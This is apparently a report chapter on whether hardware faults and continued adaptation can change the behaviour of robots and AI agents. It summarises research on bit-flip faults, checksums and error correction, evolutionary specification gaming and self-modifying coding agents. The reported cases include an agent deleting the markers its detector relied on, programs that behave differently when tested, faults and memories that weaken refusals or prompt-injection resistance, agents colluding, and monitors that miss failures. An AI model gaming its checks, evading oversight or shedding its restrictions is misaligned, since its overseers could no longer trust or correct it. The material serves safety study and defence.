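But the average of 220 years is misleading for an individual robot, because all 18 incidents came from permanent defects in 13 GPUs. Most chips never had a problem, and a few had it repeatedly. Zheng and colleagues studied 23 such chips, also at ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. According to the manufacturer's analysis, the likely cause was wear, as heavy use slowly changes the electrical resistance inside the circuits. Once a chip started making errors, it usually made more over time. Temperature, clock speed and memory-error counts looked normal, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the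 bad chips. A robot can therefore pass its factory tests and develop a silent fault a year later.

None of these figures comes from a robot. Robots face vibration and temperature changes that a data centre avoids, and in space they face much more radiation, so their rates could be higher. Ordinary breakdowns may still matter more. *Evolving Robust Robots* (Keane, 2018), a student project at Swarthmore College, cites an old survey of search-and-rescue and military robots whose operators had to step in about every two minutes. More than half of the failures were in the control system or the moving parts.

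### Can a fault give a robot a new aim?

A broken robot does its job badly, unlike a robot with a new aim, which would do something else competently. This difference matters because a broken robot tends to get stuck or crash, which people notice.

No single bit flip gives the two-wheeled robot a new aim. The nine harmful flips all leave it circling. Both sign bits have to flip for it to turn away from the lamp on both sides, which might look like an aim. The two weights have 64 bits in total, so there are 2,016 possible pairs, and only this pair has that effect.

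Keane tested robots much like this one. He evolved networks that steered a simulated wheeled robot around obstacles to a light, and then disabled some sensors or added noise. Losing the sonar sensors on one side, which measure distance, did the most harm. Networks that had evolved with noise performed better after this loss than those that had not. But Keane did not alter the networks' weights, and he measured only how much light the robots found. That measure could not distinguish a robot that had picked up some other habit from one that was bad at finding light.

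The most direct evidence comes from *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026), which tested three recent language models of 27 to 30 billion weights, each acting as an agent that uses software tools. In more than 4,300 runs, the researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight, then compared the results with over 2,400 clean runs.

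Most of the faults did nothing or broke something obvious. On a set of smart-home tasks, one model's accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%. In the most obvious failure, the model repeated a single word or symbol until it hit its length limit. Agents never recovered from this, but they did recover from some badly formed tool commands by noticing that nothing had happened and trying again. A few faults were harder to spot because the agent stayed fluent and issued a valid command with the wrong content, such as a misread number or an unrequested change to a payment. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* likewise found that bit flips can make a model state falsehoods.

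The results on harmful behaviour are mixed. One test puts the agent in situations where it could take a harmful action. With faults, such actions rose from 33.3% to 42.2% of runs in one model. In the other two, they fell slightly from 5.6%, to 3.4% in one and 4.5% in the other. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effect of faults from ordinary variation between runs. The model that got worse already behaved harmfully in a third of its runs without faults, so the faults may only have made an existing tendency more common.

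Rubey and colleagues also tested whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. On average, the faults made almost no difference. The team then took one fault that had caused an agent to obey, consisting of two flipped bits, and ran the damaged model on the whole test. It obeyed in 43% of cases, up from 31% without the fault. In one group of tasks, set in a workplace chat system, the figure rose from 57% to 92%. The damaged model also did its ordinary work slightly better than before. This shows that two flipped bits can weaken a restriction and leave the skills intact, but not how common such faults are, since the team picked this one because it had already made an agent obey.

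Deliberate bit flips can do more than accidental ones. Liu and Chen cite work in which flipping a single chosen bit planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input. Changing just one or two bits can therefore give a working network new behaviour, but random faults rarely change the right ones. On present evidence, an accidental fault can break a machine and occasionally weaken its restraints, but none of these experiments found a fault that gave a machine a goal of its own.

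### Copying without mutation

Owners can prevent nearly all accidental changes in a network that is supposed to stay the same, and copying errors are the easiest to prevent. If a network has 500 million weights of 32 bits each, or 16 billion bits, and copying gets one bit in a trillion wrong, the expected number of errors is 0.016 per copy. The chance of a perfect copy is then e^(-0.016), or about 98.4%. If each robot copied its network from the previous one without any checks, the hundredth copy would have only about a 20% chance of matching the original.

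A checksum, a short number that a computer calculates from all the bits of a file, solves this. A good checksum changes completely if even one bit of the file does. The chance that a damaged file has the same 256-bit checksum as the original is about 1 in 10^77. The receiving robot compares the checksums and requests the file again in the 1.6% of cases where they differ. The comparison with biology fails here because animals can't check their DNA this exactly, whereas machines can have heredity with practically no mutation.

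Checking copies with a checksum weakens the premise that escaped changes persist and spread, at least for copying errors. If the original network was already bad, the checksum only guarantees a faithful copy of it. Checksums also don't limit the number of copies. For machines that build copies of themselves, limiting that number would mean controlling their supply of parts and materials.

Errors can also occur after copying, while the weights sit in memory. Error-correcting memory deals with most of these by storing extra bits. In a small version, seven positions hold four data bits and three check bits, with the check bits at positions 1, 2 and 4. The check bit at position 1 makes the number of ones even across positions 1, 3, 5 and 7. The one at position 2 does the same for 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the one at position 4 for 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the bit at position 6 flips, the checks at 2 and 4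 fail, and adding 2 and 4 gives the position of the bit to flip back.

This scheme fails when two bits in the same group flip, which is why Rubey and colleagues flipped two bits at a time. Common versions add a check that detects a double error but can't repair it. Lei and colleagues found a GPU whose memory changed one bit of a stored number between writing and reading without triggering the error correction. Error correction also can't help when the memory is fine but the chip calculates wrongly, which was the usual problem at ByteDance.

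Redundancy protects against wrong calculations. Three computers can run the same network and vote on each motor command. If each makes a mistake once in a million commands, independently of the others, two of them will be wrong on the same command only about three times in a trillion. But all three will make the same mistake if they share a bug.

Finally, the robot can keep a verified copy of its network in memory it cannot overwrite. Each time it starts, it compares the checksum of its working weights with the stored checksum and restores the copy if they differ. For a robot with fixed weights, the premise that its network keeps changing is then practically false, as long as somebody also replaces defective chips.

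### Checks for a robot that learns

A robot that is meant to learn can't rely on a fixed checksum of its weights to detect faults. When learning moves a weight from 0.5 to 0.548, the checksum changes as much as it would after a fault, so it can't be used to tell the two apart.

A partial solution is to calculate a new checksum after each update and verify it before the next update, which detects bits that flip between updates. But if the chip makes an error during an update, the new checksum will match the wrong weights, so the check won't detect the error.

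Running the update on two chips can expose a hardware fault. If both chips start from the same weights, data and random numbers, their results should agree to the last bit. This works even when the learning method uses randomness, because a computer can record its random numbers and reuse them. Zheng and colleagues found that making training repeatable in this way changed the time per step by less than 0.01%, but running every update twice doubles the work.

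Other methods need less computation because they repeat only the calculations that look suspicious. Ma and colleagues tried a classic check that compares sums of the numbers going in and out of a calculation, but it could not reliably distinguish faults from ordinary rounding. Lei and colleagues made it work by keeping the sums at higher precision. They also compared the results of calculations that training already does twice, and reran doubtful calculations when the chips were idle. Their system slowed training by only 0.86% and missed one faulty GPU that they know of. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a check that runs before each update takes effect. In tests on two small models, it caught 71% and 63% of planted faults, with one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. It caught fewer than half of the smallest faults. Altenbernd and colleagues redo the latest step whenever an update looks harmful,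 which largely prevented lasting damage in their experiments.

If a fault gets past these checks, the robot has to go back to an earlier version of itself, which may be faulty too. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a fault that appears in only one step in 10,000 can spoil ten or more saved copies before anyone notices. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, point out that a model that overwrites its own weights may have no clean copy. Their method for such cases scales each block of the network slightly up and down and measures how much the error changes. An unusually sensitive block is probably damaged, and scaling it down restores some of the performance. But without a clean copy for comparison, the method can't identify the damaged weight.

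A learning robot should keep several old versions of its neural network and a log of its experience. After a hardware fault, its owners can restore a version from before the fault and replay the log on a working chip to recover what the robot had learned.

These checks verify the arithmetic of learning, but they can't show whether what the robot learned is any good. If the robot spends a week learning from a dirty sensor, two healthy chips will compute the same bad weights, and every check will pass.

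## Behaviour that nobody foresaw

Accidental faults mostly break a robot or have no effect. The best-known surprises come from systems that people deliberately varied, keeping the versions that scored well. These cases support the premise that a changing network can do things nobody foresaw. They may also support the premise that nobody can keep such behaviour within bounds, depending on what "unforeseen" means.

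### Unpredicted, unimagined and out of bounds

Behaviour is unpredicted if nobody worked out in advance exactly what the system would do. It is unimagined if nobody had thought of that kind of behaviour. It is out of bounds if the designers would have forbidden it if asked.

A strong chess program's moves are unpredicted, since anyone who could predict them could play equally well. But the program never moves a rook diagonally, because a fixed part of it allows only legal moves. Behaviour can also be unacceptable without being a surprise. The two-wheeled robot's owners may have imagined it rolling out through the warehouse door, but they still wouldn't want it to.

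Unpredicted behaviour is extremely common. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) points out that the only way to know the outcome of many computer programs is to run them. If that alone made control impossible, people couldn't control much ordinary software either.

### Odd solutions that did the job

Lehman and colleagues collected 32 stories of surprises from people who evolve programs and robots. In one, Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici used robots with the same sensors and wheels as the two-wheeled robot. They let evolution set the weights between the sensors and the wheels to find out whether it would produce the same classic design.

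The robots reached the light, but often in other ways. Some backed into it while facing the dark, and others spun towards it in lopsided loops. Watson and Ficici found that a huge range of weights produces spinning, while the classic design needs them to be delicately balanced. Spinning also worked at higher speeds, coped better with differences between individual robots and got stuck in corners less often, so a robot that circles isn't necessarily broken. Nobody had imagined this behaviour, but it stayed well within bounds, and a fence would have stopped the robots however they moved.

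A more famous case is the electronic circuit in Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. Thompson used a chip of small logic cells that software can rewire, and a genotype of 1,800 bits set the functions and connections of 100 cells. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. Many people thought this was impossible, because the chip had no clock to time the tones and each cell reacts about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

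Thompson tested each circuit on the real chip with five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored it by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. After about 4,100 generations with a population of 50, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find out which mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output. These cells may have influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but he did not establish which.

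No engineer would have designed such a circuit, but Thompson had set up the experiment so that the search could use anything the silicon could do. The circuit was fragile because it depended on the conditions in which it had evolved. It worked perfectly within about five degrees of 31°C, the range it had been exposed to as it evolved, but at 23.5°C and 43°C its output flickered. When Thompson moved the final population to another part of the same chip, the previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. A hundred more generations restored perfect performance.

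### Robots that hid their food

In some experiments, selection produced behaviour that looks like deceit. In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) evolved simulated robots that competed for food. Groups of ten moved around an arena three metres square with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and the robots could tell them apart only from very close up. A robot gained a point for each unit of time near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. It could also flash a blue light that the others could see. A neural network with 33 weights controlled its movements and its light. The best-scoring fifth of 1,000 robots became the parents of the next generation.

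At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so there was more blue light there and other robots began to follow the light. But only eight of the ten robots had room to feed, so a robot that flashed beside the food attracted rivals and tended to lose points. After about 50 generations, the robots were flashing less near the food than near the poison. In the last ten of the 500 generations, 61.5% of the robots never flashed near the food.

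Mitri and colleagues had expected the robots to hide where the food was, since biological theory predicts that unrelated competitors will conceal such information. They were surprised that the concealment never became complete. They found that as the light became less informative, the robots responded to it less, so flashing lost a robot fewer points and the selection against it weakened. According to Lehman and colleagues, some robots in these experiments also evolved a trick that nobody had imagined. They kept their lights on after finding food but drove behind it, where the others couldn't see them.

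An earlier experiment with the same set-up shows how much the robots' behaviour depends on what people select for. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) varied whether the robots in a group were genetically identical and whether selection acted on individuals or on whole groups. When the robots were identical and the best groups reproduced, useful signals evolved. The robots flashed near the food in 12 of 20 runs and near the poison in the other 8. When the robots were unrelated and the best individuals reproduced, they flashed far from the food, which drew others away from it. Those groups did worse than groups without lights. The evolved networks behaved the same way in real robots.

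Someone who wanted a cooperative team but selected the best individuals would therefore have got behaviour that was out of bounds, though a biologist could have foreseen it.

### Perfect scores from broken programs

The clearest out-of-bounds case in the collection by Lehman and colleagues involves GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which were stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, which caused the scoring code to give perfect scores to that program and all the others.

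Nobody had foreseen this trick, but the experimenters could have prevented it anyway by denying the programs permission to delete those files. They lost control of the score because the programs being scored could tamper with it.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a more capable system, repeated this mistake. It is partly named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

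A run starts with one coding agent. It consists of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a small program that lets the model run commands and edit files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. It writes this feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
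4. The new agent takes a programming test. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The language model's weights never change, so everything that evolves is ordinary code around the model. The procedure for choosing parents and keeping the archive is also fixed.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a test of real problems from open-source software, compared with 20.0% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had acquired more precise editing tools and had begun to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. When the team always used the original agent to write the changes, progress soon slowed, so the improvements had helped the system improve itself.

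Most of this progress seems to have been real, rather than tricks that worked only on one test, because it carried over to another test and a newer model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had not encountered during its evolution. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, while the original agent with the same model solved 19.0%.

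The gaming occurred in a side experiment about a fault in the language model. In long sessions, the model sometimes invented a tool's result instead of running the tool. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the developers' own summary, describes a fake log which showed that software tests had passed, although they had never run. The agent later treated the log as real and assumed that its code worked.

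Zhang and colleagues asked the system to evolve a way to stop the model imitating tools instead of running them. To measure success, they had the agent's program write markers in the log whenever a tool really ran. Markers in text that the model had written itself showed that it was imitating a tool. In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with genuine fixes, which included removing invented results from the output. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its ancestry, because its code no longer wrote the markers, although the instructions said to leave them alone. The detector found no markers and recorded a success, but the underlying problem remained.

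The team caught this because the archive keeps every version of the code, so they could trace the perfect score to the edit that removed the markers. They had already hidden the scoring code from the agents because they found that agents gamed the score more often when they could read it. Sakana AI acknowledges that this case was easy to detect and that preventing such attempts will take more work. People could read this edit because it was a few lines of code, but nobody could read a similar change spread over millions of weights, even with a record of it.

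The agents ran under strict time limits in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what a program can reach. Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour. The marker trick broke an explicit instruction, but it did not get the agent out of the sandbox.

Developers don't always catch such gaming themselves. Another Sakana system evolved programs for GPUs, and its developers claimed that some ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the programs were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. A Twitter user discovered this by examining the published programs.

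### What the successors can edit

Later systems differ in how much of themselves they can change. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent can rewrite its own code, but the instructions for producing a new version are partly fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) removes much of that restriction by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that writes the modifications in one editable program. The system can therefore change how it makes future changes, and the design extends to tasks other than coding.

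Other designs keep more of the system fixed. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves only its exploration strategy. Dream-RSI tests new strategies on replays of earlier discoveries and leaves the underlying coding agent unchanged. SICA, a self-editing agent from 2025, has an independent verification step after each change, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026).

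Systems also differ in when they edit and how they choose what to edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how productive its descendants are, so an agent that is mediocre at its own tasks can still be worth keeping.

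Control depends most on whether a system can edit how it is evaluated. The marker trick worked because the code that wrote the markers was part of the agent, so the agent could change it. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. The more freedom a system has to rewrite itself, the more carefully its owners need to prevent it from changing the scoring code and the record of changes.

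### Why surprises cluster around the score

Random mutations go in every direction, but selection keeps only those that score well enough, so the results are more limited than people often imagine. The score is a simplified version of what people want. Selection tends to produce the behaviour they want when the score matches it, perhaps in a strange form such as spinning, but it can produce something else that scores well when the two differ. Lehman and colleagues think such a mismatch is probably the most common way evolution surprises the people who use it.

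The two-wheeled robot's own fitness score has such a gap. If the left sensor's weight is a and the right sensor's weight is b, the turns for the two lamp positions add up to:

fitness = (a - 0.6b) + (b - 0.6a) = 0.4(a + b)

Selection depends only on the sum of the weights, so it increases the sum and leaves the difference between them to chance. The table compares four robots.

| Weights (a, b) | Turn, lamp on left | Turn, lamp on right | Fitness | Worse of the two turns |
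|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| (0.65, 0.7) | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| (1.5, 0) | 1.50 | -0.90 | 0.60 | -0.90 |
| (5, 5) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The robot with weights (1.5, 0) always turns left, even when the lamp is on its right. It still beats the robot with weights (0.65, 0.7), which turns toward the lamp on both sides. The robot with weights (5, 5) does far better than either, but it drives ten times as fast as the original and might well crash into the lamp.

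An owner who studied this formula could predict both problems before building anything. Selection on this score favours fast robots and allows lopsided ones. It works against a robot that flees the lamp, since weights of (-0.5, -0.5) give a fitness of -0.40. The exact surprise may be hard to guess, but the owner can use the formula to decide where to look for it.

This pattern has limits. If a score doesn't measure something, selection doesn't protect it, and it can change by chance or as a side effect. Thompson's score measured performance only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and a language model that trains on its own output can lose its trained-in refusals if nothing measures them. The pattern also doesn't apply to changes that bypass testing, such as hardware faults.

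These stories can't show how often out-of-bounds behaviour occurs, because Lehman and colleagues chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising, and people don't usually submit uneventful runs. They also warn that surprises look more predictable afterwards than they were. This applies to the formula above, where a flaw in two weights is much easier to spot than one in a score for a whole warehouse robot.

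### Better scores and the limits of testing

People can often fix the score once they know how a system exploits it. GenProg's users changed their scores or banned certain actions, and eventually got properly repaired programs. The owners of the two-wheeled robot could base its score on only the worse of its two turns. The robot that always turns left would then drop from 0.60 to -0.90.

But the robot with weights (5, 5) would still win, so the owners would need another fix for speed. Peter Krcah had this problem when he bred simulated creatures to jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose off the ground, and some evolved into long poles with a heavy head. These toppled over and swung their foot into the air, scoring almost ten times as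 high as before without jumping.

People can repair only the exploits they have noticed, and tests to find the others cover only a sample of what a robot can do. Suppose the warehouse robot escapes on one night in 1,000, on average. A 100-night trial would then have about a 90% chance of passing without an escape (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). To be 95% confident that escapes are rarer than one night in 1,000, the owners would need about 3,000 nights without one, which would take a single robot more than eight years. A fleet of 1,000 identical robots could complete the test in three nights, but if each robot did escape on one night in 1,000, the fleet would lose about one robot every night.

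This calculation also assumes that the robot stays the same. If its network changes after 2,000 quiet nights, those nights are evidence about the new network only if the change had small effects, which the owners would have to check separately.

The trial must also resemble normal work. Thompson planned to make his circuits more robust by testing each on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, but noted that he could not cover every combination of conditions. A robot can meet far more combinations than a chip on a laboratory bench.

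Selection can even produce programs that behave differently in a test than in normal operation. Charles Ofria wanted to stop small self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then rose again. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs and that programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

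Ofria changed the test so that its inputs looked like those in normal operation. Certain tasks sped up a program's copying, and some programs then evolved to do these tasks only some of the time. A program that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could copy itself faster afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves during normal operation and removing any that would have outpaced their ancestors.

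## Whether restrictions survive continued adaptation

Ofria's programs evolved ways around a restriction that a test was supposed to enforce. A restriction can also be lost because no test covers it. Safety drift is the gradual loss of a trained-in restriction while a system adapts for some other purpose. It can happen without an attacker or a hostile aim if updates are kept based only on task success. If drift is common, a robot that was safe on delivery may be unsafe a year later. Restarting it won't help, because the change is saved in its weights or memory.

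### A brake that nobody tests

Suppose the two-wheeled robot has a third sensor, which reads 1.0 when a person stands in front of it and 0 otherwise. This sensor connects to both wheels with a weight of -0.5. If a person is in front of the robot and a lamp straight ahead makes both light sensors read 1.0, each wheel gets 0.5 × 1.0 - 0.5 × 1.0 = 0, so the robot stops.

The robot's weights keep mutating, and its owners score it only on how well it finds the lamp in an empty room. The person sensor always reads 0 there, so its weight doesn't affect the score and selection doesn't remove mutations to it. If the weight starts at −0.5 and each round adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total noise after n rounds has a standard deviation of 0.1√n, which is 0.5 after 25 rounds. By then there is about a 16% chance that the weight is above zero and the robot speeds up when somebody steps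 in front of it. After 100 rounds the chance is about 31%.

If people walk through the room during the test and only speed counts, evolution removes the brake much faster, because robots that stop for people lose time and mutants with weaker brakes win. But if the owners disqualify any robot that touches a person, selection preserves the brake. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of software agents, likewise describes leaving constraints out of selection as a possible cause of drift. It does not claim that usefulness and safety necessarily conflict.

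### The odds after 100 updates

Suppose each update has a 99% chance of preserving a restriction, independently of the other updates, and a lost restriction never comes back. The chance that the restriction survives 100 updates is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. It falls below one half after 69 updates. For the restriction to have a 95% chance of surviving 1,000 updates, the chance of losing it in each update would have to be about one in 20,000.

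If each restriction had a 0.99 chance of surviving each update, and updates were independent, about 37% would survive 100 updates. Real updates are rarely independent, so this estimate may be too low or too high. It is too low if some restrictions are more durable than others. For example, if half are never lost and the other half survive each update with probability 0.98, the average survival probability starts at 0.99, but about 57% survive 100 updates. The estimate is too high if a system that breaks a rule and gets a reward becomes more likely to break it again, which may happen.

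If 1,000 identical robots install the same 100 updates, either all of them lose the restriction or none do. The formula leaves out the fact that owners can notice a loss and undo it.

### Four ways to lose a restriction

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) provides the most varied evidence. It applies the self-modification rule to four parts of agents built on language models (the model, memory, tools and workflow) and tests each part separately.

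To study changes to the model, the team used Absolute Zero, a method in which a language model trains itself by inventing and solving coding problems. A computer checks the answers by running the code. The team compared models of 7 and 14 billion weights before and after this training, and all of them gave more unsafe answers afterwards, although the problems contained nothing openly harmful. Safety declined gradually over a run of 200 training steps, with measurements every 10 steps. Another self-trained agent, which operates desktop software, avoided phishing websites before its training but clicked on them afterwards.

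Memory had a larger effect in one test, even though no weights changed. A coding agent called SE-Agent, built on a Qwen model with 480 billion weights, worked through 50 ordinary software problems three times and wrote down strategies that had helped. Shao and colleagues then gave it 160 requests for malicious code, with and without those strategies. It refused 99.4% of the requests without them and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The remaining quarter of its answers with the strategies were neither refusals nor successes.

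An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved acceptably for 50 rounds. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had fallen sharply. In a related test, the researchers wrote the memories themselves for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. Several leading models acted against the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases, compared with none when they had no memory. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. The test shows how easily bad memories can mislead an agent, but not how often an agent would form such memories by itself, because the researchers chose them.

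In the tool experiments, agents did a harmless job, such as unpacking an archive of files, and could save the program they wrote for it. A second job reused the program where it could do damage, for example on an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. In a separate test, agents looked over popular software projects in which researchers had hidden malicious code. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of them. These results are weak evidence of drift because there was no earlier, safer version of the agents to compare them with, so they may have been careless from the start.

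For the workflow, a program called AFlow rearranged the steps in which a model writes code over 20 rounds and kept the arrangement that scored best on ordinary programming problems. The winner was an innocuous-looking arrangement in which the model wrote three solutions and then chose among them, but refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The model tended to choose the most detailed solution, so it passed over a version that only simulated contacting an attacker's server and chose one that actually contacted it.

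Shao and colleagues also tried simple remedies. They gave the self-trained model some extra safety training, told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, told the tool users to check projects for danger, and added an instruction to the selection step to consider safety.

| Part of the agent | Measure | Before adapting | After adapting | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
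| Model (Absolute Zero, 7 billion weights) | Safe answers | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Refusals of malicious requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools (Qwen3-235B) | Refusals of infected projects | Not measured | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Refusals of malicious requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The remedies recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals for memory and workflow. The tool users improved far more but still accepted nearly a third of the infected projects.

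### Why harmless experience weakens refusals

Shao and colleagues suspect that safety training is easy to disturb because developers usually add it after a model has acquired most of its abilities. They cite research suggesting that the effects of safety training can be superficial. They also suspect that agents trust their past experience too much, and that repeated feedback strengthens an existing tendency to put the goal first.

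Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, studied agents that completed harmless tasks, stored short lessons from them and looked up the three most relevant lessons for each new task. The agents' weights stayed fixed. The team tested seven models with harmful instructions, on websites and in a simulated household, and all seven carried out more of the instructions than before they had stored any lessons. In the household, the increase ranged from 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, went from carrying out 30.1% of the harmful instructions to 39.0%.

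The lessons also made the agents' instructions longer, which can itself confuse a model. To test whether length was the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with filler instructions of the same length. In a version of the household test where memory grew during use, DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out 24.5% of harmful instructions without lessons, 32.3% with lessons and 24.5% with filler, so the content of the lessons caused the increase.

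The team read through the cases that had turned from safe to unsafe and found that most involved lessons about how to do something, such as how to light something or how to open a container and put an object in it. The lessons came from tasks the agents were supposed to complete, so they covered how to act and almost never when to stop. The agents became even less safe when they retrieved more lessons at once.

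But in 18% to 39% of the household cases, the lessons had mainly taught the agent to format its commands properly, so it now succeeded at harmful tasks that it had previously tried and failed to do. These agents had not lost a restriction, because their own errors had been preventing the harm.

The timing doesn't fit a constant risk per update either. Harmful behaviour rose sharply at first and then levelled off well above its starting level, although Zhao and colleagues report that safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. No model returned to its original level of safety by itself.

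### Pairing each agent with a copy that cannot change

Comparing averages before and after adaptation can't show whether a particular failure came from the agent's changes or from chance. *SEABENCH* (Das, Viswanathan et al., 2026) therefore paired each self-modifying agent with a copy that could not modify itself. It used three recent models: Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna.

The agents were personal assistants to a fictional user, with access to 89 files, including emails, appointments, bank records and health data. Each agent could change one of three parts of itself: its standing instructions, its way of handling memory or its set of reusable tools. The benchmark had 48 task sequences, one for every combination of these three parts with four areas of work and four kinds of harm. In each sequence, the agent first did five ordinary tasks, during which it could modify itself. It then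 took five safety tests with self-modification switched off. It received feedback on whether it completed the ordinary tasks, but never on whether it behaved safely.

The team searched for failures. Each sequence began with 12 candidate tasks and 12 candidate safety tests, and the search kept five of each, including only safety tests that the unchanged copy of the agent passed. A language model then rewrote each test up to five times, looking for a version that the modified agent failed and the unchanged copy still passed. Another model judged whether the failure could be traced to something the agent had changed.

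Self-modification helped the agents complete more of the tasks in the safety tests, 47.2% compared with 35.7% for the unchanged copies. But the modified agents also behaved unsafely in 316 of the 720 tests (43.9%), while the unchanged copies never did. Kimi K2.5 behaved unsafely most often, in 60.8% of its tests, followed by Grok 4.3 at 40.8% and GPT 5.6 Luna at 30.0%.

The unchanged copies scored zero largely because the search threw out tests that they failed. A fairer comparison counts every version of every test that the search tried. The modified agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%). The unchanged copies were also far from safe, failing 833 of the same number (24.3%). Only the modified agent failed on 514 versions, and only the unchanged copy failed on 242. This comparison may still exaggerate the effect of self-modification, because the search was steering towards tests that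 modified agents fail. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is about 8 percentage points rather than 44.

The changes are easy to read, so the mechanism is clearer than in the experiments with weights. After filling in insurance forms, one agent wrote itself a permanent instruction to include full membership numbers in all such work. It later put the user's insurance and bank account numbers into a casual message to a friend about dinner. The request had asked for those details, but the unchanged copy of the agent did not disclose them. Another agent made a rule to assume it had the usual authority when a task needed approval. A third built a tool that hid private details only when asked.

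Changing tools was riskiest, with failures in 55.8% of tests, compared with 38.8% for standing instructions and 37.1% for memory. A mistake in a tool carries over into every later job that uses it, and the agent may never re-examine the tool's contents.

Das and colleagues also tried to catch the failures before they did harm by checking the reasoning Kimi K2.5 writes before it answers. Their monitor caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the failures that came from instructions or memory but only 54.8% of those that came from tools, because the reasoning can look harmless when the danger is inside the tool. The method requires access to the full reasoning, which some companies hide.

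### When one breach leads to the next

The 37% estimate treats the risk from each update as independent. *Alignment Tipping Process* (Han, Xiong et al., 2025) argues that drift can instead reinforce itself. If an agent breaks a rule and does well, that success becomes part of the experience that guides its next decision.

They tested this with eight agents that had to decide whether to collude. In one version, collusion succeeded if at least four agents took part. Each colluder's capital grew by 20% if collusion succeeded and shrank by 20% if it failed, while agents that stayed out kept what they had. An agent therefore does better on average by colluding than by staying honest only if the chance that at least three of the other seven join is above one half. If each joins independently with probability q, this happens when q is above about 0.36.

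Han and colleagues trained some of the agents to avoid collusion. At the start, 76.8% of the untrained agents colluded, compared with 57.1% after one kind of training and 35.7% after another. The agents then played three rounds and could see what everyone had done. When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, early successes drew in more agents and the effect of the training faded. In one run, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight. When collusion needed six or eight agents, early attempts failed and collusion fell, often to almost nothing. The same kind of feedback can therefore destroy a restriction or restore it, depending on whether early violations succeed.

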